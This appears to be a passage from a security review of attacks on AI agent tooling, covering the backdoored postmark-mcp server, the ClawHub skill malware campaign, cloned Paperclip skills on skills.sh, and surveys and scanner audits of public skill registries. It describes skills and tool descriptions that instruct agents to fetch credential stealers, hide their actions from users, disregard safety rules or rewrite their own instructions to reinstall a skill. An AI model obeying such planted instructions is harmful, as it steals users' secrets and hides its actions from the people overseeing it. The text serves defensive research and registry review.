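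Koi warns that a tool can be legitimate "for months" before it turns malicious, and Postmark says the attacker "built trust over 15 versions". By Snyk's dates, all those versions came out within about two days. The xz attacker, by comparison, spent more than two years winning trust. Postmark-mcp probably gained more trust from copying a real company's name than from its short record.

Koi presents its estimate of the damage as a guess. It assumed that 20% of 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use, and estimated that about 300 organizations were sending 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. The Hacker News reports 1,643 downloads in total. That figure includes the harmless versions, and a single system that automatically fetched every release would have added more than 15 downloads.

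Koi sells the kind of monitoring that it credits with the discovery, and Snyk sells scanners, but the main finding doesn't depend on Koi's account. Snyk published the malicious code, and OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database, records the conclusion of Google's open source security team that the package became malicious in version 1.0.16. Postmark confirmed that it was not involved in the package and had not published its server on npm before the incident.

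### The ClawHub campaign

OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Target OpenClaw Users* (2026) dates the first skills in this campaign to 27 January 2026. Attackers had published 28 by 29 January and added hundreds more between 31 January and 2 February. OpenSourceMalware listed 386 skills from seven accounts, 354 of them from one account, hightower6eu. Attackers disguised many as tools for trading cryptocurrency, summarizing videos or keeping software up to date.

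The documentation claimed that the skill needed another program and told the user to download and run it. That program stole passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. Koi (2026) examined every skill then on ClawHub and attributed 335 of the 341 malicious ones to this campaign. According to Koi's descriptions, only three of the 341 had the harmful function in their own code, and the rest relied on setup instructions.

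These instructions were barely hidden. OpenSourceMalware found many of the harmful steps in plain text in the first paragraph of SKILL.md, and its experienced team found the first within a few minutes. Some of these skills don't strictly contain a hidden instruction, because the text often addressed the user instead of the agent. They are still a useful test of whether anyone reads skills critically, since a suspicious reader needed no special tools to notice the harmful steps. The earliest skills had been public for almost a week when several research teams reported the campaign at about the same time.

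Ordinary malware scanning was less effective than reading the tool's instructions. *From Automation to Infection* (2026), by the Google-owned scanning service VirusTotal, describes a finance skill that no antivirus engine flagged because the package contained almost no code. VirusTotal also had a language model read the skill, and the model recognized the setup step as a way to deliver malware. Several antivirus engines did flag the programs that the instructions led to, but by then a user would already have followed the instructions.

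According to OpenSourceMalware, hightower6eu's skills had almost 7,000 downloads, or about 20 each. Researchers probably made some of these downloads, since Koi was examining the whole registry. Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign* reports that a single skill from another account had 7,743 downloads. A machine could be infected only if the user, or an agent acting for the user, also carried out the setup step after downloading a skill. Nobody has published how many did.

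Snyk found the popular skill on 2 February, and ClawHub removed it the next day. Later that day, Snyk discovered a renamed copy from the same attacker, which had nearly 100 installations and was still active when Snyk published its warning on 4 February. OpenSourceMalware said it had tried several times to reach ClawHub's administrators and OpenClaw's founder, Peter Steinberger, before Steinberger replied. ClawHub deleted hightower6eu's account, but most of the campaign's skills were still in the project's public GitHub repository when OpenSourceMalware published its report. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, later found that ClawHub had removed the early skills or marked them as malicious.

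The Hacker News' *Malicious ClawHub Skills* (2026) reports that the ClawHub registry began scanning every published skill with VirusTotal. According to The Decoder, ClawHub automatically approves skills that the scan classifies as harmless, attaches a warning to suspicious ones and blocks malicious ones. It also rescans all active skills daily.

Several of the companies stood to benefit commercially from their reports. Koi used its report to promote its own checker, which is a skill on ClawHub, and VirusTotal used its report to propose a partnership that ClawHub soon accepted. But the companies' technical findings agree. Koi and VirusTotal identified the same file as the final Mac malware, and Koi, OpenSourceMalware and Snyk traced the attack to the same server. The campaign's existence and method are therefore well established, though the number of victims is unknown.

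### The cloned skills on skills.sh

On 2 July 2026 someone using the GitHub account karli-paperclip copied the source code of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, including its skills, into an organization with a similar name. According to Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain*, the copied skills appeared on skills.sh by 5 July, when one already showed 2,264 installs. The skill files were still identical to the originals.

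On 6 July the attacker added malicious code to the surrounding program but left the skills alone. The skills turned malicious on 11 July, when the attacker placed the same setup document in seven locations. The document contained written instructions for the agent to run a program that it would fetch and that searched the machine for passwords and access keys, and to install the attacker's altered version of Paperclip.

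The main skill files described legitimate tasks. An agent would open the setup document only when it needed to install or start Paperclip, and a reviewer who read only SKILL.md would have missed the harmful step.

Zenity Labs found the skills late on 1 August, three weeks after they turned malicious. Its researchers were preparing a conference talk and ran another large batch of skills in a contained environment to see what they did. Vercel, which runs skills.sh, and Microsoft's GitHub removed the skills and repositories within 12 hours of hearing from Zenity. The Next Web's *Malicious AI 'skills' turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* notes that anyone who had installed one still had to remove it by hand. Zenity also found a different skill that told the agent to change its own standing instructions so that it would reinstall the skill if someone deleted it.

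The family's install counters added up to more than 1.7 million, but one user could easily account for several installs because many of the skills referred to one another and came from the same repository. Zenity doesn't know how many separate victims there were. On 11 July the site's trending list showed 46,600 installs across six of the skills, which suggests that most of the 1.7 million came after the skills had turned malicious.

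The same attacker was much less successful on PyPI, the main registry for Python packages. Amazon's Inspector service and a researcher, Kamil Mańkowski, reported a malicious package less than two hours after it was published there on 13 July. Mańkowski reported a second one, published on 20 July, within an hour. PyPI recorded downloads of both projects until 26 July, so the reports did not end their use immediately.

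Two other differences between the PyPI packages and the skills could each explain much of the gap between two hours and three weeks. The packages contained the password-stealing program, while the skills told the agent to fetch it from elsewhere. PyPI has also existed for much longer and has more people and scanners watching new releases. The comparison therefore doesn't show that reviewers catch malicious code but miss malicious prose.

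Zenity sells security for agents and announced the findings together with a free service for testing skills (Zenity, 2026). The PyPI reports provide some outside confirmation, because the packages sent stolen data to the same server as the skills did. The quick removals by Vercel and GitHub also support Zenity's account, but they don't show how many people the attack harmed.

### Why approving one version says nothing about the next

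A skill's files can change while its name, publisher and install count stay the same. Someone who reviewed the cloned Paperclip skills on 8 July and called the skill files harmless would have been correct, but from 11 July new users got different files under the same listing. Even a careful review on 8 July would not have covered those files.

The harmless period also helped the attacker, because the skills could gain installs and a place on the trending list. A clean record would be better evidence of honesty if it were harder to build. The skills' record took six days to build, and the counterfeit Postmark server's took about two.

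Even a publisher with a long, genuine record can release a malicious version of its software. *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that two releases of Microsoft's agent-framework package on PyPI contained code that stole access credentials.

A remote MCP server's tool descriptions can change without a new version being released. *Deadbugz* (Fogel, 2026) describes a server presented as a tool for formatting and summarizing text. After a little normal use, it began returning tool descriptions with instructions for the agent to look for passwords and keys and hide this from the user. A brief test would have found only the harmless descriptions.

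The attacker tried to spread this server on 10 August by sending 23 proposed changes to public software projects in 74 minutes. When Fogel's team reviewed the proposals, the projects had merged none of them, and only four were still open. That is encouraging, but a maintainer may have rejected a proposal simply because the project didn't need a text formatter. By contrast, according to The Hacker News (2026), the security firm AIR reported in June that a popular community repository had merged its harmless test skill and that every scanner AIR tried had cleared it.

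### Fixed versions, signatures and repeated review

Users can pin a tool to one exact release, which the software keeps until they choose another. Users who had pinned postmark-mcp to version 1.0.15 would have avoided the blind copies. Pinning the cloned skills as they stood on 8 July would have kept out the malicious setup document, but the program around them already contained malicious code.

This doesn't protect people who first install a tool after it has become malicious, as most users of the cloned skills seem to have done, and it would keep them on the malicious version. It can also delay security fixes, and it doesn't prevent changes to the content of web pages or remote servers that the tool accesses.

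For remote MCP servers, Fogel recommends storing a fingerprint of the tool descriptions when the user approves them. A fingerprint is a short value calculated from the text, and it changes when the text does. If it changes, the client can ask for approval again before the new descriptions influence the agent. This would have exposed the change in the text-formatting server but not the Postmark backdoor, whose attacker changed the code and left the descriptions alone. It also requires users to read what they approve, and one developer in the mock-registry study admitted to approving everything by default.

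A digital signature shows that the holder of a particular key signed a file and that nobody has altered the file since, but it doesn't show whether the signer is honest. It can expose a counterfeit if users know the real publisher's key. But phanpak could have signed postmark-mcp with a personal key, and Postmark had not published its own MCP server on npm for users to compare it with. The xz attacker signed the malicious archives as a legitimate maintainer.

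A valid signature on one file also doesn't show that the rest of a package is safe. ThreatRoundup's *Fake 'Improved' Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) covers a campaign, reported by AIR, that misused a genuine, validly signed program to install malware. The original account had disappeared by 26 November, but AIR still counted 487 public repositories with the malicious files. One of the skills remained on skills.sh with passes from three security audits.

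Repeated review gives a registry another chance to catch a change, or to recognize an old attack after learning more about it. If someone had reviewed the cloned skills after every change, the malicious document would have reached a reviewer on 11 July instead of 1 August. But a scanner that can't recognize a malicious instruction may pass it every day. People can't reread everything either, since they would struggle to keep up with ClawHub's new listings alone.

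Reviewing only the changes in each update would be far less work. The Postmark backdoor was one added line, and the cloned skills turned malicious through one document, placed in seven locations, and text that led agents to it. Linux developers recognized the attempted backdoor of 2003 within 25 minutes of seeing just the changed lines. A registry could keep users on the old version until someone had reviewed the changes. This would not have stopped the ClawHub campaign, because its skills were apparently malicious from the start.

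## Surveys of malicious skills in public registries

To survey a registry, researchers collect as many of its skills as they can and search them for malicious ones. The search includes skills nobody has complained about, whereas an incident report starts with an attack that somebody noticed. The shares reported as malicious or vulnerable range from about 0.1% to nearly 47%.

Results differ widely even for the same registries. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found at least one vulnerability in 26.1% of 31,132 skills collected from the directories skills.rest and SkillsMP in December 2025. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu and colleagues) examined skills collected from the same two directories a month later and confirmed 0.16% as malicious. The papers share four authors. The directories are very unlikely to have improved that much in a month, so the difference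 must come mainly from what the researchers counted.

### Risky skills and malicious ones

*Agent Skills in the Wild* uses "vulnerability" for code meant to harm the user, careless code, and patterns that could lead to harm even if the author meant none, which the researchers' scanner couldn't reliably tell apart. In a sample of 1,218 skills, the most common problem, found in 156, was a dependency without a fixed version. Only 31 had hidden instructions, even though the sample deliberately included extra skills with rare problems like this.

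The same study rated 5.2% of skills as high severity, "strongly suggesting malicious intent." But it assigned severity by pattern, without judging each skill author's intent. Downloading and running an outside script counted as high severity, though legitimate installers do that too. The scanner also flagged 67.4% of security-testing skills, whose legitimate work involves dangerous operations.

Snyk's survey, *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, 2026), has a similar spread. It analyzed 3,984 skills and found some security issue in 1,467 (37%), a critical one in 534 (13%) and a confirmed malicious payload in 76 (1.9%). The figure of 1,467 has since circulated as a count of malicious payloads, which is about 19 times the number Snyk confirmed. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) cites Snyk's blog post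 under a title that includes "Prompt Injection in 36%, 1467 Malicious Payloads," although the survey's prompt injection check flagged 2.6% of ClawHub's skills. *MALSKILLS* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) also repeats the figure of 1,467 malicious payloads.

The highest shares of flagged skills come from the registries' own scanners. Holzbauer and colleagues report that these scanners flagged 46.8% of skills on ClawHub, 23% on skills.sh and 6% on SkillsDirectory. They suspected that many alerts were false because the scanners judged each skill without looking at the project it belonged to. To test this, they took 2,887 of the skills that both Cisco's scanner and a language model had rated as seriously suspicious. They had a model compare these with the surrounding code and documentation, after which only 15 still looked suspicious.

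Those 15 are 0.52% of the flagged skills that Holzbauer and colleagues re-examined, not of all skills. The researchers left ClawHub out of this step because its skills have no GitHub project to compare with. Two people inspected 18 of the flagged projects and judged all of them harmless, but even if one in ten were malicious, a sample of 18 would contain none about 15% of the time. An attacker can also make a malicious skill look like it belongs to a genuine project. The cloned Paperclip skills of July 2026 came with a copy of the real project and would probably have matched it well.

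A skill that isn't malicious can still be dangerous. Holzbauer and colleagues found 121 listings that pointed to seven abandoned GitHub projects whose addresses a stranger could have taken over. Even if the text of these skills was harmless, whoever claimed an address could have replaced what users received. The researchers reserved the account names to prevent this. For such reasons, Pandey and colleagues argue for measuring an author's intent separately from the skill's access. A registry needs both measurements, but only the measurement of intent can show how many hidden attacks reviewers have to find.

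### From 98,380 skills to 157

Liu and colleagues tried to identify skills that were intentionally malicious. They searched the scripts and instructions of 25,187 skills from skills.rest and 73,193 from SkillsMP for 14 suspicious patterns, such as collecting access keys or running a program fetched from the internet. They also used a language model, GPT-5.2, to analyze the text of each SKILL.md. This left 4,287 candidates, 4.4% of the total.

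The researchers ran every candidate in an isolated environment containing fake passwords and keys. They tried each skill several times with different inputs, under a 60-second limit, and recorded its network traffic and file access. In 762 cases they saw at least one warning sign, such as the skill sending the fake credentials to an outside server or contacting an address that its documentation didn't mention.

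Two authors then independently reviewed all 762 skills. They read the logs and code, compared what each skill did with what it claimed to do, and rated their confidence on a scale of one to three. A skill counted as malicious only if both rated it at least "probable," and 157 met that standard. Most of the other 605 were legitimate tools with security-related functions, such as password managers.

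### Why 157 is a minimum

The survey could have missed malicious skills at each of these stages. The initial search excluded 94,093 skills that matched no pattern, and the researchers examined only a few of them closely. When they drew 150 at random to serve as harmless examples in a test set, they replaced 12 because the two reviewers disagreed about them.

Of the 4,287 candidates, 4,130 remained unconfirmed. Two researchers examined a tenth of these, 413 skills, to see what the test runs had missed. They classified about 20 as legitimate security tools and about eight as attacks that needed more than one session to take effect. The other 385 or so, 93.2% of the sample, contained dormant triggers, which are code or instructions that act only under conditions the 60-second test had not produced.

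These results are consistent with very different totals. If the eight clear misses are typical, the unconfirmed candidates include about 80 more malicious skills, which would raise the total from 157 to around 235, or 0.24% of the collection. If all the skills with dormant triggers are malicious too, the total would be about 4,100, or 4.2%.

The paper's appendix calls the dormant group "dormant malware," but the higher total is doubtful. The unconfirmed group includes 605 skills that the reviewers had already examined and not confirmed, so a random tenth of the group should contain about 60 of them. Most of the 605 were legitimate tools, so the sample should contain more than 30 legitimate tools, yet the researchers classified only about 20 of the 413 that way. They may have applied a looser standard to the sample than in the main review. A condition that delays an action can also be harmless,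 as in a program that makes a backup only at night. The safest conclusion is that 157 is too low by an unknown amount.

Repeating the study might not produce the same 157 malicious skills either. Wang and colleagues could retrieve only 57 of them, because many of the source repositories were gone. When they ran the public version of Liu and colleagues' scanner on those 57, it detected six. They don't explain why it missed the rest, but the attackers' servers may have gone offline by then, so that a test run no longer showed anything suspicious.

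### How much of the malicious content is in prose

Liu and colleagues labeled 632 separate problems in the 157 skills, about four per skill. Of these, 532 (84%) were in SKILL.md, 8.5% were in executable scripts, and the rest were in configuration files and other sources. Someone who checked only the scripts would have missed most of the problems.

Most of these problems, however, were not attempts to manipulate the agent with words. The researchers classified 209 of the 632 as instruction-level attacks, such as telling the agent to disregard its safety rules or keep something from the user. Even if all 209 were in SKILL.md, at least 323 of the 532 problems there were of other kinds. The most common type overall was downloading and running an outside program, with 159 cases. Such a command can appear in a text file as an ordinary setup step, and a programmer would recognize it as something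 to check.

One publisher produced 85 of the 157 skills from a template, each posing as a different brand's tool, and these contained 370 of the 632 problems. But the finding about SKILL.md doesn't depend on this publisher, because even if all 370 of its problems were in SKILL.md, so were 162 of the other 262 (62%).

Other surveys also suggest that the text in malicious skills mostly serves to deliver familiar kinds of theft. Wang and colleagues assigned each of their 400 confirmed malicious skills to one main category, putting 359 under data theft and 26 under overriding instructions or deception. *MalSkillBench* (2026), a benchmark that includes 703 malicious skills found in the wild, describes the dominant pattern as conventional malware packaged for agents. Snyk instead let a skill belong to several categories, and found malicious code in all 76 of its malicious skills and prompt injection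 in 91% of them.

A reviewer therefore needs to read SKILL.md, but can often look for the same warning signs as in ordinary software. Comparing a skill's public description with its behavior also helps. In 115 of the 157 skills, Liu and colleagues found capabilities that nobody could have inferred from the description, most often contact with an undocumented server.

### Five surveys compared

Five surveys went beyond automated alerts and had people confirm which skills were malicious.

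| Survey | Registries | Skills collected | Scanned | Confirmed malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | skills.rest, SkillsMP | January 2026 | 98,380 | 157 | 0.16% |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | ClawHub, top 100 of skills.sh | By 3 February 2026 | 3,984 | 76 | 1.9% |
| Wang and colleagues | Seven, including ClawHub and skills.sh | About March 2026 | 150,108 | 400 | 0.27% |
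| Zhao and colleagues | ClawHub | 20 April 2026 | 66,157 | 627 | 0.95% |
| *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* | LobeHub, ClawHub, skills.sh | By June 2026 | 134,934 | 131 | 0.10% |

Surveys of the same registry found different shares of malicious skills, so the last column doesn't support a ranking of registries or a trend over time. In the four surveys that include ClawHub, its share was 1.9% in Snyk's, about 0.6% in Wang and colleagues', 0.95% in Zhao and colleagues' and 0.16% in the attention-based study. On skills.rest, Liu and colleagues confirmed 21 malicious skills among 25,187, while Wang and colleagues confirmed 58 among 9,643, a share about seven times as high. New uploads might explain some of this, but probably not all of it.

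The researchers defined "malicious" differently. The attention-based study focused mainly on malicious instructions and largely excluded harmful code. Its reviewers put 80 of 359 flagged skills in a separate class for offensive security tools and couldn't agree on another 121. If all the disputed skills were malicious, the count would nearly double, from 131 to 252. Snyk's count of 76, by contrast, includes two skills that it describes as taking "no malicious action per se." These two insert unwanted characters into the agent's messages and try to weaken its safety rules.

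*ClawdPwned*, a smaller audit of ClawHub, found 49 "likely malicious" skills among 2,556. One of them collects full credit card details and makes purchases on its own. Snyk treats direct access to money as a medium risk that isn't inherently malicious, so the two teams might have classified a shopping skill written carelessly but without malice differently.

Some counts also include skills that were probably never meant to hurt anyone. Of the 131 malicious skills in the attention-based study, 49 had an obvious purpose, for example because their titles described them as malicious, and the researchers suspect that people had uploaded such skills for testing. One of Liu and colleagues' examples is a copy of a presentation skill with three added lines that lead to a script for uploading the user's files. It closely resembles a presentation skill that Zhao and colleagues analyzed, from a GitHub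 repository named promptinject-agent-skills. Both are probably versions of a research demonstration. Such a skill can still harm someone who installs it, but it is weak evidence of how many criminals are active.

Copies have an even larger effect on the totals. Wang and colleagues recovered 597 skills from ClawHub's history that earlier reports had identified as malicious, and found only 100 distinct packages among them. Snyk counted a malicious skill again if an attacker republished it under another name. Counting copies makes sense for measuring what users might encounter, but the number of distinct packages is a better measure of how many different attacks reviewers must learn to recognize.

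The date of a survey matters because attackers upload in bursts. Zhao and colleagues cite Koi's audit from the time of the campaign in early February, which found 341 malicious skills among only 2,857 on ClawHub (12%). Snyk examined the registry's history up to 3 February and confirmed far fewer, partly because its team didn't have time to review everything its scanner had flagged. Its figure of 1.9% is therefore also a minimum.

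Zhao and colleagues' total seems to include skills that ClawHub had already taken down. The account hightower6eu published 354 of the 627 malicious skills they counted, the same number that OpenSourceMalware had attributed to it in early February, around the time ClawHub deleted the account. The April snapshot is also surprisingly large, since Xiong and Zhang counted slightly fewer listings in June. Most likely, the April collection drew on ClawHub's public archive, where deleted skills can remain. If so, 0.95% is the malicious share of everything uploaded over the registry's lifetime, and the share among skills a user could have installed on 20 April would be lower. Another account published 198 of the 627. Without these two publishers, 75 malicious skills remain, or 0.11%.

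Adding the five totals would count some skills more than once. For example, Snyk's survey, *ClawdPwned*, and Zhao and colleagues' results all include an account named zaycv among the malicious publishers.

In each of the large surveys, confirmed malicious skills make up less than 1% of the skills scanned. None of the surveys can measure how much higher the true share is, because people read only the skills that automated tools had selected. There is less evidence on MCP servers. *Agent Skills in the Wild* cites an early study in which 5.5% of servers had poisoned tools.

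### What outside reviewers added

About one in 630 skills in Liu and colleagues' collection was among the 157 malicious ones. After the automated search and the test runs, reviewers found one for every five skills they read. Wang and colleagues' reviewers confirmed 400 of 620 skills as malicious, or about two in three. People could make the final decisions in these surveys only because software had already discarded nearly all the other skills.

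The automated part of reviewing skills has become cheap and fast enough for registries to do themselves. The attention-based study sent the most suspicious passages from 134,934 skills to a commercial language model for an estimated $34. Liu and colleagues processed their whole collection in about 72 hours on one server.

Human judgment is harder to supply. Wang and colleagues' two main reviewers had four and two years of security experience, and a third with seven years settled their disagreements. In the attention-based study, reviewers with three and five years of experience worked from the files alone and remained divided on about a third of the flagged skills. Liu and colleagues' reviewers also had records of what each skill did when it ran. They disagreed on only nine skills, and needed further evidence, such as captured network traffic, to settle those. The latter two studies covered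 different skills, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it suggests that volunteers who can only read a listing would often fail to reach a verdict.

Many of the malicious skills had also got past a registry's own defenses. Wang and colleagues found 262 of their 400 malicious skills in three registries that advertise security checks: 230 on ClawHub, 25 on Skills Directory and seven on skills.sh. They describe these skills as previously undisclosed. The 262 made up 0.26% of the 102,739 skills, including duplicates, collected from these registries. In the other four registries, the share was 0.22%.

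Passing a registry's checks did not guarantee that a skill was safe, and outside researchers could still find malicious skills that the checks had missed. The checks were not necessarily useless, though. They may have blocked many malicious skills before Wang and colleagues did their survey, and ClawHub attracts more attackers than a directory that few people use. The share of malicious skills also differed greatly among the three registries, with about 0.6% on ClawHub and 0.02% on skills.sh.

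### Removal after a report

Liu and colleagues' survey provides the best evidence that reports lead to removal. They sent the two directories their evidence on all 157 skills. By the time they submitted their paper, 147 were gone, and the other ten were removed later. The researchers see the removals as independent confirmation of their verdicts. They are some confirmation, but a directory that receives a detailed malware report has good reason to remove the skill without investigating much further. Both directories mainly index files kept on GitHub, so removing an entry doesn't necessarily delete the files.

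The other surveys give less detail about what happened after skills were reported. Wang and colleagues had reported all 400 skills they identified and were waiting for the platforms to confirm them. The attention-based study reports that the three marketplaces were informed but gives no outcome. When Snyk published its survey, eight of its 76 malicious skills were still available on ClawHub. Some resembled skills that other researchers had already reported, and Snyk concluded that the field lacked an effective way to act on such warnings.

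Zhao and colleagues checked ClawHub again on 15 July and could still identify only 23 of their 627 malicious skills. ClawHub had labeled 19 of these malicious and four suspicious. The other 604 had disappeared, including everything from the two largest publishers.

Skills also disappear for ordinary reasons, such as developers deleting projects, renaming them or moving files. *Agent Skills in the Wild* dropped 7,353 of the 42,447 skills it first collected (17%) because the repositories no longer existed, and Holzbauer and colleagues found 21,800 directory entries whose skills were missing from the repositories they pointed to. But a loss of 96% is much greater than 17%, and the complete disappearance of two malicious publishers suggests that someone acted against them.

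Zhao and colleagues don't identify who got the skills removed. A user may have complained, a security company may have sent a list, or ClawHub's own scanner may have caught the skills on a later pass. The attackers could also have deleted some themselves, as the publisher of the counterfeit Postmark server did after Koi contacted them. If part of the collection came from the archive, many of the skills were probably gone before April, and the July check can't show when they were removed.

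## Audits of user feedback and scanner verdicts in registries

Outside surveys are occasional, so a user choosing a skill usually relies on the scan results, download counts, stars and any user feedback that the registry displays. Three studies of ClawHub, published between June and November 2026, found that users leave almost no written feedback and that the registry's scanners seldom agree.

### How the registries review skills now

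ClawHub has become stricter since the malware campaign of early 2026. Under OpenClaw's first announced scanning policy, a skill went online while the scan ran in the background. According to OpenClaw's *Publishing*, a new release now stays pending until it passes automated checks, and users can't find it in search or install it before then. ClawHub doesn't publish the release if the checks find malicious content, fail repeatedly or time out.

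In early 2026, ClawHub required a publisher's GitHub account to be at least one week old. The minimum may since have risen to 14 days, the figure in an error message quoted in a user-written guide on ClawHub. Publishers can label their skills with their own topics, but ClawHub rejects words such as "verified", "trusted" and "audited", which would look like endorsements.

The set of scanners keeps changing. In July 2026, OpenClaw listed VirusTotal and SkillSpector, a scanner from the chipmaker NVIDIA. By September it had added A.I.G, from the Chinese company Tencent, and by late November it no longer listed VirusTotal. A.I.G cannot block a skill. Its findings and SkillSpector's go to ClawScan, ClawHub's own audit system, where an AI model weighs them together with the skill's files, declared permissions and stated purpose, and gives the verdict. OpenClaw's *ClawScan* (2026) calls this last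 stage a judge.

Users see a status and a risk level for each skill. "Pass" means the audit found no visible issue above low risk, "Review" means the user should read the findings first, "Warn" signals a high-impact concern, and "Malicious" means the user should not install the skill. The risk level describes how much power the skill has when used as intended. An honest skill for publishing blog posts can be rated medium because it acts through the user's account.

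The scanners on skills.sh belong to three outside companies, Gen Digital, Snyk and Socket. Yang and colleagues could not study how the scanners reach their verdicts, because all three run only on the companies' servers. Users can open a separate page for an audit, such as Gen Agent Trust Hub's *clawddocs* (2026), which shows a pass, the audit date and a short explanation. Gen Agent Trust Hub (2026) rated another skill as medium risk because it installs further skills from ClawHub, and their text could contain instructions from strangers. Vercel appears to have published much less than OpenClaw about how users can report a skill and what happens next.

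### Whether user reports hide a skill

According to a copy of OpenClaw's *docs* from early 2026, ClawHub skills with more than three unique user reports "are auto hidden by default". Each user could have up to 20 active reports at a time.

The rule no longer appears in ClawHub's moderation guidance. It was missing from the version OpenClaw had online in May 2026, and the late November version gives no number of reports. OpenClaw's *HTTP API* instead describes a queue of reports. Any signed-in user can file a report with a reason, and a moderator then confirms or dismisses it with a written note and can hide the skill in the same step. The software might still contain a threshold that the documentation omits, but the published procedure now depends on a moderator's decision.

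Under the old rule, someone with four accounts could have hidden a competitor's legitimate skill. A moderator can prevent that, but a malicious skill may stay available while the report is pending, and the moderation page gives no deadline for a response. OpenSourceMalware had to contact ClawHub several times in February before anyone replied.

Only moderators and administrators can read the queue, so a user considering a skill can't see whether others have complained about it. ClawHub also automatically checks publishers' accounts each day for signs of abuse. It can send a warning automatically, and may ban an account that remains above its threshold after the warning's deadline.

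### Many downloads, few comments

Xiong and Zhang measured how much feedback ClawHub's skills receive, using three snapshots of the registry from 20 March, 22 June and 14 July 2026. The June collection overwrote most of the March records, so the researchers rebuilt the March snapshot by combining the 31,031 June listings created by 20 March with archived records of skills that were no longer listed, for a total of 33,399. They used the July snapshot only to check which of the June skills were still listed.

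In June, only 1.72% of the 65,175 skills had a comment, and 77.86% had neither a comment nor a star. The median skill had 515 downloads, so lack of exposure doesn't explain the missing feedback. By then, ClawHub had also stopped displaying the text of comments, so the existing ones were no use to other users.

Xiong and Zhang searched the readable skills for signs of 12 kinds of power, such as running commands, using the network or handling passwords, and found at least one in 85.06% of them. The share was nearly the same among skills with no stars or comments, at 84.34%, or 42,160 skills. The search mostly matched text patterns such as web addresses and words for credentials, so it shows what skills mention and probably overstates what they do. Skills with comments mentioned slightly more kinds of power on average (2.92) than skills with no feedback (2.32). Users rarely comment on any skill,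 but this difference suggests that they don't neglect powerful ones in particular.

A lack of complaints is weak evidence that a skill is safe, because it may only mean that nobody has opened SKILL.md. Stars are also hard to interpret, because a malicious skill can do its advertised job well, and a satisfied user may star it without knowing what else it does.

### Popularity and continued listing

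If users or moderators gradually removed bad skills, popular skills might be more likely to stay listed. Xiong and Zhang tested this with seven features, including downloads, stars and the number of versions. Of the skills listed on 22 June, 97.54% were still listed on 14 July, while 1,601 had disappeared.

Surviving skills did not consistently have more downloads than vanished ones. In random pairs of one surviving and one vanished skill, the survivor had more downloads about 60% of the time, counting ties as half. Among skills created by 20 March, the figure was only about 32%.

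Age explains much of the reversal. Newer skills had less time to collect downloads and disappeared more often. Of those created after 20 March, 3.3% were gone by July, compared with 1.5% of the older ones. Combining the two groups made it look as if skills disappeared because they had few downloads. Within the older group, after a further adjustment for age, skills with more downloads were less likely to stay listed. None of the seven features passed all of the researchers' tests for a stable link with continued listing.

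This didn't test safety directly, because authors also delete harmless skills and three weeks is a short period. It does show that popular skills aren't necessarily the ones that last. Known attacks are a better reason for caution about popularity. One malicious skill on ClawHub had 7,743 downloads, 15 times the median in June, and the cloned Paperclip skills reached the trending list on skills.sh.

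Downloads are more useful for deciding what to review first. The top 10% of skills, about 6,500, accounted for 46.93% of all downloads, so moderators who read them would cover almost half of the registry's use, if downloads are a good measure of use. Moderators who read only those skills would miss attackers who publish hundreds of little-used ones, as hightower6eu did.

### Why three scanners disagree

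*ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) compared three scanners' results on 67,453 skills, nearly the whole registry on 31 May. At least one scanner flagged 35,600 skills, more than half. Of these, 29,153 (82%) had a flag from only one scanner, and 468 had flags from all three.

The scanners look for different things. VirusTotal combines results from about 70 antivirus engines and website-reputation services, and is best at recognizing known malware in a skill's files. Static analysis searches text and code for fixed patterns, such as dangerous commands or exposed passwords. SkillSpector uses both rules and an AI model to assess whether a skill's instructions and the powers it requests create a risk.

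The overlap between VirusTotal's and SkillSpector's flags is close to what chance would produce. VirusTotal flagged 5,225 skills and SkillSpector flagged 32,856. Both flagged 3,286 of the same skills, compared with about 2,545 expected if their flags were unrelated.

Koc and colleagues also compared the flags with ClawScan's verdicts:

| ClawScan verdict | Skills | Flagged by VirusTotal | Flagged by static analysis | Flagged by SkillSpector | Flagged by none |
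|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 41,743 | 4.4% | 3.2% | 32.7% | 63.4% |
| Suspicious | 25,504 | 12.7% | 12.0% | 75.3% | 20.9% |
| Malicious | 206 | 72.8% | 12.6% | 6.8% | 24.3% |

SkillSpector flagged three-quarters of the suspicious skills but only 14 of the 206 malicious ones. Koc and colleagues attribute this to where the evidence is, since most of the malicious verdicts seem to rest on malware in bundled files, which SkillSpector is not designed to recognize. But a registry that relied on VirusTotal alone would have missed most concerns about instructions and excessive powers.

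The table doesn't show which scanner was right. An AI model, almost always OpenAI's GPT-5.5, produced the verdicts after seeing the scanners' results, and the published data include no human labels. SkillSpector also relies partly on an AI model, so it may agree with the verdicts because the two make similar mistakes. The researchers work for the OpenClaw Foundation, which runs the registry, and NVIDIA, which makes SkillSpector, though their main finding doesn't make either look good.

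Some disagreements arise from judging the same skill by different criteria. SkillSpector gave its highest risk score to a skill that copies meeting notes to the user's computer, because the skill uses the person's login session. ClawScan rated it clean because it openly disclosed this. ClawScan rated a Roku TV controller suspicious, although a known OpenClaw maintainer had published it, because it could also take commands through channels that its description didn't properly disclose. Another skill got a malicious verdict for helping users evade websites' bot defenses, though it may not harm the person who installs it.

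### Checking the scanners against human reviewers

Xiong and Zhang compared three scanners (VirusTotal, static analysis and an AI-based scanner) with human judgments to find out how often the scanners are right. In June, 61,990 skills had a usable result from all three, and the scanners disagreed on 23,702 of them (38%).

The researchers could audit only skills whose exact files they had, so they kept the 276 whose latest version matched their March archive in every file. At least one scanner had flagged 122 of these, and none had flagged the other 154.

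They then divided the flagged skills into seven groups, one for each possible combination of scanners that flagged them, and the unflagged skills into three groups by how many kinds of power they mentioned. They drew 180 skills at random from these ten groups, 80 flagged and 100 unflagged, with at least one from each group. This could overrepresent rare combinations, so they weighted the results to correct for it. If a group has 30 skills and the sample includes 20 of them, each sampled skill counts as 1.5.

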